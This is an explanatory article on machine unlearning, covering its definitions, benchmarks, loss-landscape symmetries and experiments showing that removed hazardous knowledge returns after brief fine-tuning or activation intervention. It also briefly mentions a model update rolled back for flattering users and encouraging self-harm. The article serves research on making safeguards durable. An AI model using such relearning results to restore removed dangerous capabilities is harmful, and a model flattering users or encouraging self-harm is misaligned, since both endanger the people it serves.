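# What loss-landscape symmetries imply for permanently removing capabilities from trained models

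## Unlearning, relearning and what permanent removal would mean

Machine unlearning changes a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had not learned some of its training data or acquired some capability. Interest grew out of privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data deleted, and has since spread to copyrighted text and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In relearning, further training brings the removed behaviour back. How easily that happens depends partly on the geometry of the loss landscape. An enormous number of internal settings make a network compute exactly the same function, and paths of good performance often connect separately trained networks. Because so many settings perform well, some that restore a removed capability might always be close to the network's current settings.

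### Weights, loss and the landscape

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, for instance, takes text and returns a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. The models in unlearning experiments often have several billion weights. A model's full set of weights, written θ, is a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.

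The loss, L(θ), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on a given set of examples. For a language model it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word, so a confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss and a confident wrong one adds a lot. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the loss landscape as the graph of this function over the space of weights, so the height at each weight setting is its loss. Each dataset has its own landscape, and unlearning depends on this because the same model can have low loss on cookery questions and high loss on virology.

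Training is mostly a matter of walking downhill. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient ∇L, and takes a small step the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where η is the step size. Take a "network" with a single weight w that should output 1, and let the loss be (w − 1)². Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, then about 0.59, in ever shorter steps as the slope flattens. The pace of such a walk depends on the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends around a weight setting; in many dimensions a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, records it. Fine-tuning is the same walk begun from a model that someone has already trained, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

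### What counts as unlearning

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which the model must still perform well, often the rest of the training data. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. This new model is the retrained baseline, the standard for judging methods that use less compute.

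Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, turn this standard into a definition. Training involves chance, so retraining on the retain set yields a distribution of possible weights. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model follows the same distribution, and approximate if it comes within a stated distance of it, measured on either the weights or the outputs. The retrained baseline may still answer some forget-set questions sensibly from what it learned elsewhere, so a model that refuses every such question also differs from the baseline. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who must unlearn a set of mathematical solutions used without permission. If the model no longer answers those problems but still solves similar ones, the influence of the solutions may well persist, and the skill is legitimate only if the retrained baseline also has it.

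Complete retraining is the baseline for unlearning, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls it generally infeasible for these models because of the scale of the data, and adds that outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. The survey adopts a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should preserve everything else. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict sense and call the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. Their distinction is reasonable, because when the target is a capability, there is often no list of documents whose deletion would define success. But the broad sense, which also covers removing capabilities, is now standard, and most work on hazardous knowledge relies on it.

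### How the methods work

Two families of methods recur in this literature. One raises the loss on the forget set. Its crudest member, gradient ascent, walks uphill on the forget-set landscape. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds a counterweight; Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested it as a baseline in the form

minimise L(retain set) − L(forget set).

The minus sign causes trouble, because the loss has no ceiling and the objective can go on improving for as long as the model gets worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon reduced models to gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, minimises the average over the forget set of

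(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive constant. Once p has fallen far below p₀ the expression is close to zero and nearly flat, so the push to go further fades.

The other family disrupts internal representations, the lists of numbers (activations) that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Its best-known member is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which grew out of a method first published as CUT in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps the activations for retain-set text near their original values.

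NPO and RMU are not designed to imitate retraining. Yoon and colleagues say NPO suppresses output likelihoods and RMU obfuscates, and that neither kind of method in general reproduces a model trained without the data to be unlearned.

### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU is the benchmark closest to the strict definition. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models cannot have read about them elsewhere, and a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors can stand in for the retrained baseline and takes little compute to produce. The main score, forget quality, is based on a "truth ratio", which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one. Forget quality is the p-value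 of a statistical test comparing the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the baseline, so a high score means the test finds little evidence of a difference between the two models. A second score, model utility, covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts. When Maini and colleagues tried to remove just 1% of the authors, none of their four methods reached a p-value of 0.05.

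*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria: the model should not reproduce the text verbatim, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data; the model should keep its other abilities; and the method should work for large removals and for a series of removals. Of eight methods, most reduced verbatim recall and factual knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data. Leakage can come from removing too much as well as too little. If the loss on a passage is higher than on text the model has never seen, that reveals the removal.

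Li and colleagues wrote WMDP, a benchmark of several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, to test for dangerous capabilities. They call it a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous material but not the material itself. An unlearned model should score near 25% on WMDP, the rate expected from guessing, and as well as before on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. CUT lowered the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, its scores on MMLU's ordinary virology and computer security questions fell steeply. WMDP has no retrained baseline, so a low score is evidence only that the model no longer shows a capability, and Yoon and colleagues object to reading it as anything more.

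*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) considers the existing benchmarks unreliable even for what they are meant to measure. It calls for tests that word the same fact in many ways, because forgetting may hold only for the prompts used in training. The TOFU, MUSE and WMDP scores also don't account for relearning.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

Permanent removal can mean three things that do not always occur together: the behaviour is absent, the information is absent, or recovering the capability is as hard as learning it from scratch.

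Absence of behaviour means the model does not produce the unwanted output when prompted. Most benchmark scores measure this, and it is the weakest of the claims. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which paraphrasing the prompt, switching languages or rounding the weights to lower precision brought back supposedly forgotten answers.

Information is absent when nobody could work out the answer from the model's internals, whatever the model outputs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Let Y be the correct answer to a question from the removed domain and Z the model's internal representation of that question. Removal is complete when the mutual information I(Y; Z) is zero, meaning that no decoder given Z can predict Y better than someone who knows only how common each answer is.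 Li and colleagues looked for leftover information by training linear classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models, and these did only slightly better than chance. That result is encouraging but well short of the definition, which rules out every decoder, including nonlinear ones.

The remaining meaning concerns what it takes to get the behaviour back. Recovery time is the number of training steps, under a stated training procedure, before the removed behaviour reaches a set level. Rosati and colleagues write it as the smallest t at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a threshold ε:

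τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }.

In the one-weight example, with ε = 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, recovery takes four steps from w = 0 and one step from w = 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, recovery from w = 0 also takes only one step, so a recovery time means little without a stated procedure. For a removal to be permanent in this sense, the unlearned model should need at least as many steps as the retrained baseline. That baseline can already read, reason and follow instructions, so "learning afresh" means adding the missing subject to a competent model rather than training from random weights.

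Tamper resistance is the broader notion of how well a removal survives changes to the weights, chiefly further training. Rosati and colleagues prove that erasing the information does not guarantee tamper resistance. Mutual information describes what the released model reveals with its weights unchanged, while recovery time depends on how its outputs change once training starts to move the weights.

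How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues were mainly thinking of closed models, where a company performs the unlearning and then lets customers send prompts. In that setting, a robust absence of behaviour is most of what the company needs, and if it fails, the company can repair the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nobody can recall those copies, and their holders can switch off any external filter and fine-tune the model on whatever they like. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning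 on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. For open weights, "permanent" therefore has to describe how much time and money it takes to restore the capability. The number of fine-tuning steps is only a partial measure of this, because the same paper estimates that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Symmetries, paths and subnetworks

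A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves the function it computes unchanged. The simplest is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, more than 10¹⁵⁷. Networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, have another symmetry. Multiplying the weights coming into such a neuron by a positive number c and dividing those going out by c has no net effect, because the two changes cancel. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have further symmetries. All the weight settings that symmetries can reach from a given one are its equivalent weights, which mathematicians call an orbit.

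A loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along a path between two models, above the value interpolated from its two ends. If the path φ(t) runs from θ₁ at t = 0 to θ₂ at t = 1, the barrier is

B = max over t of [ L(φ(t)) − (1 − t) L(θ₁) − t L(θ₂) ].

Two trained models are mode connected if some path between them has no loss barrier (B = 0). Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use this condition and distinguish two common kinds of path. The first is a straight line, which needs no search. If it has no barrier, the models are linearly mode connected. The second is a quadratic curve, (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂, which bends towards a third weight setting θ₁₂ that the experimenter finds by training. Zhao and colleagues date the discovery of such curves between independently trained networks to 2018. Continuous symmetries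 such as ReLU rescaling account for some of them, because the loss is constant along an orbit.

A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its weights are set to zero. A large network contains a vast number of subnetworks, and some may compute useful functions that the full network does not.

### Two neurons, swapped

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these ideas fit together. It has one input x, two ReLU neurons with input weights w₁ and w₂, and output weights a₁ and a₂:

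f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x).

A two-neuron ReLU network with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1) computes f(x) = x. The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Either neuron alone is a subnetwork that is correct on half of the number line and outputs zero on the other half. Swapping the neurons changes both the input and output weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Each of the four weights moves by 2, so the two settings are √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 apart.

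Along the straight line between them, at a fraction t of the way, both sets of weights equal (1 − 2t) times their starting values, and the network computes

f(x) = (1 − 2t)² x.

At the midpoint every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Suppose the loss is the average squared error, and the inputs are spread evenly around zero with an average square of 1. The loss along the line is then 16t²(1 − t)², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so a barrier of 1 separates the two perfect networks.

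A curved path helps only somewhat, because w₁ must pass through zero on any continuous path from 1 to −1. At that point only the second neuron contributes, and it can cover only half of the inputs, so the loss is at least 1/2. These two equivalent settings are therefore not mode connected.

With one spare neuron, the first two neurons can swap places while the network computes f(x) = x throughout. The spare neuron starts with an output weight of 0, so its input weight can be set to 1 without effect. The first neuron's output weight then gradually shifts onto the spare. The first neuron now contributes nothing, so its input weight can move from 1 to −1 without effect, after which the second neuron's output weight shifts onto it. The second neuron's input weight then moves from −1 to 1, and the spare's output weight shifts onto it. Zhao and colleagues report a general theorem of this kind for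 networks with tanh neurons (a smooth alternative to ReLU): adding one neuron per layer to a network of minimal size joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set.

The midpoint of the two-neuron network also resembles very thorough unlearning, because the network's output there carries no information about x. Weights that compute the function perfectly are only a distance of 2 away on either side. But gradient descent started exactly at the midpoint never moves, because all the weights are zero, which makes the gradient zero. A small shift towards either solution is enough to start it moving, though slowly at first.

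Applying a symmetry to an unlearned network does not restore the lost function. It produces another network with the same gap, so the damaged model has symmetric copies just as the intact one does. Relearning depends on how these two sets of copies lie relative to each other, and on whether training can get from the damaged set to the intact one in few steps. This leaves open whether the existence of many good weight settings implies a short way back to a removed behaviour.

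## The view that a removed behaviour can be rebuilt from many directions

On the most pessimistic view, a little further training will always rebuild a removed capability, because a large network can implement it in so many ways.

1. A large network has an enormous number of weight settings that perform any task it is able to learn.
2. These settings lie close together, or low-loss paths join them, so a competent network is never far from one that performs the task.
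3. Unlearning moves the weights only a little and leaves most of the machinery behind the capability intact.
4. Training on almost any sensible data pulls the weights back towards good settings, and settings that are good in general tend to include the removed capability.
5. So a short course of further training, from almost any side, restores the capability.

If this view is right, better unlearning methods would help very little, because the problem comes from the loss landscape and every method leaves the model somewhere in that landscape. The first premise is hardly in doubt, since symmetries alone are enough to establish it. Most of the view's appeal comes from relearning experiments, which test some of the other premises much better than others.

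### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

If an unlearned model can answer the forget-set questions after being fine-tuned on the forget set, it may have recovered old knowledge or simply learned the answers again. Deeb and Roger distinguish these cases in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They unlearned facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help date another, so any held-out fact that comes back must have remained in the weights.

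Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, after three kinds of unlearning: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. The need to spare the retain set was not the only reason the methods failed. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

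The one exception came when Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach the model random birthdays for invented people, then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates under 35%. Because the questions have four options, guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so these two removals were close to complete. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it is.

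A high recovery rate shows that a method hid the facts, but they may still be present when the rate is low. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts would not uncover the others.

Hu, Fu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), tested how closely retraining data must resemble the unlearned material to bring it back. They first made a model unlearn Harry Potter, then trained it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. When the unlearning was shallow, they could recover her name more than 70% of the time, but recovery became harder the further unlearning had moved the model from the original. In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to unlearn the hazardous material behind WMDP, and GPT-4 then rated the model's answers an average of 1.27 on a ten-point scale. Training on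 harmless public text about neighbouring topics, which did not contain the answers, raised the average to 6.2. Gradient ascent often leaves a model barely able to write, so part of that rise may come from restored fluency rather than restored hazardous knowledge.

In their most informative experiment, a toy one, Hu and colleagues taught a model long lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, unlearned the lists, and then trained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again. Recovery eventually reached 100% with seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, but stayed at zero with a single repetition. The choice of relearning text mattered just as much. English name lists ending in "Anthony" gave 100% recovery, English women's names 20%, and gibberish 9%. These results are far from showing that a removed behaviour can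 be rebuilt from "almost any side". Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how strongly the relearning data and the target were correlated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that a shared topic plays only a limited role and that shared sentence structure is the main factor.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), by Łucki, Wei and colleagues, compares unlearning with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. The original model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 29.9%, NPO to 29.5% and a standard form of refusal training to 27.9%. Brief training on a few retain-set examples, which contain nothing from the forget set, then raised the three scores to 61.6%, 52.7% and 57.0%. By this measure, RMU was less durable than the refusal training it was meant to improve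 on. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly conceal hazardous knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method it covers and finds fine-tuning especially effective.

### Newer figures, with a retrained baseline

The 2024 experiments mostly compare a relearned model with the original. A comparison with the retrained baseline is more useful here, because it shows how much of the recovery is ordinary learning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using TOFU's fictional authors. It measures extraction strength, which is 1 − k/n when an answer has n tokens (words or word-fragments) and the model must be given the first k to complete the rest word for word. The table gives the results for a Llama model with three billion weights, before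 and after one pass through different training data.

| Model | Before relearning | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| GradDiff | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

RMU starts slightly below the baseline, so it would look successful on an ordinary test, but its score ends nine times higher. Indirect data recovers far less than the two sets together, but for gradient ascent the retain set alone nearly triples the score. Researchers have also seen recovery from retain data in image classifiers. The results vary with model size too. In a one-billion-weight version, the retain set alone raised RMU's score from 0.105 to 0.412.

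Some newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole, instead of entry by entry, stays close to the retrained baseline throughout relearning on a tenth of the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats Deeb and Roger's test on newer methods and finds that targeting the minor components of a model's representations reduces recovery, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well before relearning. However, *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that does very well on TOFU and reports that both it and a recent competitor perform worse after retraining on the forget set.

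### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues, in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), ask when relearning fails as well as when it works. They sort outcomes along two axes. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning, on no more data than the forget set contains, brings forget-set performance almost back to where it began:

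E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ) ≈ 0,

where E is accuracy on the forget set, θ₀ the original weights and θᵣ the weights after relearning. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible and not catastrophic, and in their main experiments Xu and colleagues never saw it.

They also, in effect, tested the "many directions" claim directly. They used 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to make a model with six billion weights unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, lowering its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. They then trained copies of it on different data.

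| Relearning data | Accuracy with a tenth of the data | Accuracy with all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.05% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.02% | 65.7% |

Training on any of the three kinds of data restores most of the original performance, though two of them take much longer. This is the best evidence for the view, but Xu and colleagues class this case as catastrophic, meaning the model was broken in general, so unrelated text may have been repairing its basic ability to predict words. Much of the accuracy on abstracts and code is presumably ordinary competence, which a retrained baseline would also have. They define reversibility by comparing the relearned model only with the original, which cannot distinguish recovery of that competence from recovery of specific memories.

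To see what had happened inside the model, they compared its activations before and after. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the leading direction in the original model and in the altered one. PCA shift records where the average activation has moved, in the plane of the original model's two leading directions. Averaging the size of that movement over all L layers gives the mean PCA distance,

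d = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁰‖,

where pᵢ⁰ and pᵢ are the positions for layer i before and after. A third measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a layer still treats the same inputs as similar to one another. The fourth, Fisher information, averages squared gradients to show how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

In the three-way test, unlearning raised the mean PCA distance to 31.7. Full relearning reduced it to 2.2 with the forget set, 7.5 with the retain set and 9.1 with unrelated text. Much more aggressive gradient ascent raised the distance to about 133, and relearning reduced it only to about 105, while forget-set accuracy stayed at 2.1%. That removal lasted, but retain accuracy was just 1.8%, so the model was barely usable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds a similar pattern across four models. Under identical relearning,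 16 unlearned versions regained more than five percentage points, and 14 of these had changed substantially without collapsing. On one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, all three collapsed versions stayed collapsed.

Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted removal with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy dropped from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and are right to be cautious, because they tested relearning only with retain-set and unrelated data in these runs, and because retain accuracy had fallen by 14 points, a large drop for forgetting meant to be non-catastrophic.

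They explain the difference between the reversible and irreversible cases with a perturbation model, in which unlearning adds an error Eᵢ to the weight matrix Wᵢ of each layer. The change in the network's output is then a sum of terms containing one error, terms containing two, and so on. With two layers of one weight each and no activation function, it is

(w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂) − w₁w₂ = e₁w₂ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂.

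If both weights are 1 and both errors are 0.1, the single-error terms add up to 0.2 and the last term is only 0.01. If both errors are 1, the single-error terms add up to 2 and the last term is 1. Small errors therefore act almost separately, while large errors spread over many layers compound. Xu and colleagues associate small errors with reversible forgetting and large, widespread ones with permanent damage. They add that a small change near the output can ruin accuracy while the deeper representations stay intact. This account fits their measurements, but it describes how damage accumulates and doesn't include a training step, so it can't establish that small damage is quick to repair.

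### From many solutions to a short path

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its first premise, because the number of weight settings that perform a task does not determine how far any of them is from a particular starting point. A space with billions of dimensions has room for a vast number of settings that are all far apart. Even when a solution is nearby, gradient descent may not reach it. In the two-neuron network, training that starts at the midpoint never reaches the perfect settings nearby.

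The abundance of capable settings does not explain why an unlearned model relearns quickly. The loss on the forget set depends on the architecture and the data, so an unlearned model and a retrained baseline with the same architecture are two points in the same landscape, with the same capable settings. But in Chen and colleagues' test, the baseline went only from 0.064 to 0.082, while RMU, starting from about the same level, reached 0.755. Longer training would teach the baseline the missing facts, but the difference in speed must come from where the unlearned model is in the landscape and what it still contains, which is the subject of the third premise.

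The relearning results strongly support that premise, at least for the common methods. The held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment could only have come from the weights. The fourth premise, that almost any data will do, has more limited support. Related data often works, but unrelated data had little effect in Hu and colleagues' toy experiment. It worked slowly in Xu and colleagues' test, where training had to repair a broken model.

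Relearning experiments do not test the claim that capable settings are close together or connected. They start from one unlearned model and record whether the behaviour returns. They do not map the other solutions or show whether low-loss paths lead to them, and they can't show whether spare subnetworks could take over the function. "Many directions" is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues varied the training data, not the starting region of weight space, and nothing in their results suggests that the runs ended at different solutions. The fall in PCA distance suggests a return to something like the original representations. That looks more like several routes to one solution than routes to many solutions, although two networks can have similar activations and still differ in their weights.

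### Suppression as a rival explanation

Fast recovery has a simpler explanation if the machinery behind the capability survives unlearning. Unlearning may add a shallow mechanism that blocks the capability in certain contexts, and further training may just remove the block. This explanation doesn't depend on how many other solutions the landscape contains.

Łucki and colleagues have the most direct evidence that unlearning can suppress a capability without removing it. By intervening on the RMU model's activations, they raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, level with the original model's. They left the weights unchanged, so the model cannot have found a new solution in weight space. Deeb and Roger created suppression deliberately. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays using only the second half. The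 frozen layers must still have contained the facts, but accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%. Their retraining test quickly brought it back to 83%. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows one way suppression can happen in a very small network. A usable signal can persist below a ReLU neuron's threshold, and resetting the one number that controls the threshold partly exposes it. The paper notes that this does not establish that language models work the same way.

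Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this idea in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025). They suppose that standard unlearning creates one "inhibitor" shared by the whole forget set, which would explain why training on any part of the set restores the rest. If so, it should be possible to build several inhibitors that cover different parts. They divide the forget set into A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while retaining B and C, so whatever blocks A must not affect them. The second stage unlearns A and B while retaining C, and the third unlearns all three. Relearning B should then remove the later inhibitors, because they cover B, and bring back C. The inhibitor specific to A should remain, so A should stay unlearned.

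A simple classifier with only A and B to forget behaved roughly as predicted. Relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93% after standard unlearning, but only from 1% to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored B almost completely. Layering also produced a one-way barrier in a language model unlearned on WMDP with RMU. Relearning C brought accuracy on A to 43% under ordinary RMU but only 26% under layered RMU, about the rate expected from guessing. Layering did not help in the opposite direction, where relearning A brought accuracy on C to 50% with layering and 45% without it. The barrier was weaker when Qian and colleagues retrained the model on raw text instead of questions, with accuracy on A after relearning C reaching 36% rather than 26%.

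The abundance of solutions does not easily explain the asymmetry, because the layered and ordinary models share an architecture and so have the same solutions available. They differ in the order in which training blocked things. But nobody has observed the inhibitors, and the hypothesis can fit a fairly wide range of results. In a small language model the barrier ran in both directions, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the last stage being able to create either a shared inhibitor or a separate one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still calls the mechanism of unlearning controversial and accepts that its own methods may only mask knowledge.

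The two explanations of fast recovery imply different relearning speeds for a model whose machinery for the capability has been destroyed. If recovery is fast because a block was lifted, that model should relearn about as slowly as the retrained baseline. If it is fast because many nearby solutions exist, destroying the machinery should barely slow relearning. Testing layered unlearning cannot separate the two explanations, because the method adds more blocks and leaves the machinery behind them in place.

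## The view that removal lasts if the right weights move far enough

If an unlearned model relearns quickly because most of the mechanisms behind the capability are still intact, one remedy is to disrupt more of them. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, so a short run cannot move them far. It can easily restore the capability if unlearning left the weights close to their original values, but may not if unlearning moved them a long way. On this view, developers could estimate how long a removal will last by comparing the weights before and after unlearning, without running a relearning experiment.

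A simple bound supports the intuition. Under gradient descent with step size η and gradient norms of at most G, T steps move the weights by at most ηGT. If the nearest weight setting with the removed capability is a distance d away, recovery takes at least d/(ηG) steps. But nobody knows where that setting is. The only capable setting a developer knows is the original model, and its distance is only an upper limit on d, since another may be closer. The case for this view rests on experiments in which distance from the original model was a good enough substitute for d.

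### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, worked with small image classifiers, where successful removal is much easier to define because an experimenter can delete particular photographs, retrain from scratch and compare the results. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane images.

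A network will recognise the aeroplane in an ordinary photograph even if it never trained on that photograph, so accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show whether unlearning worked. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose atypical images, which classifiers tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. The retrained baseline classified slightly under half of these correctly.

Three unlearning methods seemed to match the baseline, reducing forget-set accuracy to near its level. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. Circuit Breakers does something similar to the internal representations, and random relabelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set.

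Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model further on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' forget-set accuracy climbed from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the baseline's stayed just under 50%. If training on the retained images were enough for a network to recognise the odd aeroplanes, the baseline would have improved too, so the influence of the forget set must have survived in the unlearned weights. Few language-model results are this clear, because few have an exact baseline.

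The results were similar when the forget set contained atypical images from all ten classes. The baseline's accuracy was very low and stayed low, while many unlearned models again returned to nearly 100%. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist further training, added no resistance here. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which can restore forgotten answers in language models, did not restore accuracy on the forgotten images. A simple audit would not have caught the problem. A basic membership-inference test, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data, did little better than chance on every method except random relabelling.

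When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images that the network had never seen, recovery was somewhat weaker. Training on the old data again seems to move the weights back slightly more than training on fresh data of the same kind.

### Distance and barriers as predictors

Two comparisons with the original model separated the methods that failed from those that resisted relearning better. The simpler is the Euclidean distance between the unlearned and original weights, ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling moved the weights very little. The methods called catastrophic forgetting and L1 Sparse moved them further and resisted relearning better. Catastrophic forgetting continues training on the retain set while shrinking every weight a little at each step, and L1 Sparse uses a penalty that favours weights of exactly zero.

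The other comparison is linear mode connectivity. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight line between the weights of the original and unlearned models. They found no barrier for SCRUB, but they did find one for catastrophic forgetting, L1 Sparse and the retrained baseline, even though the baseline had started from the same initial weights as the original.

They then designed three methods to increase distance or create a barrier deliberately:

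- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and repairs the model by training it on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with a reward for moving away from the original, so that it minimises something of the form L(retain set) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖, where λ sets the size of the reward.
- CBFT, short for connectivity-based fine-tuning, lowers the retain-set loss of the new model while raising the loss, on both sets, at the midpoint between the new model and the original.

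Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT built a larger loss barrier than the other methods, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted relearning less. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance from the original weights predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than barrier size does.

The figures for two of the methods show both the benefit and the drawback of moving the weights farther. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the test images are ordinary ones used to measure general ability.

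| Method | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after retain-set training | Test accuracy after retain-set training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 epoch | 100.0% | 99.99% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 epochs | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion, 1 epoch | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 epochs | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion achieves more in one epoch than catastrophic forgetting does in a hundred. It still ends some way above the baseline, and its test accuracy is about four points below that of a model that has hardly changed. Before the extra retain-set training, the gap was closer to eight points. Of all the methods tested, those that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

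The ranking of methods is less secure than the main finding. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, reasoning that the differences were large. That reasoning is fair for a jump from 50% to 100%, but less so for the gaps between defences. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CBFT resisted relearning strongly after all. On ResNet-34, a network with nearly twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable, possibly because the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings.

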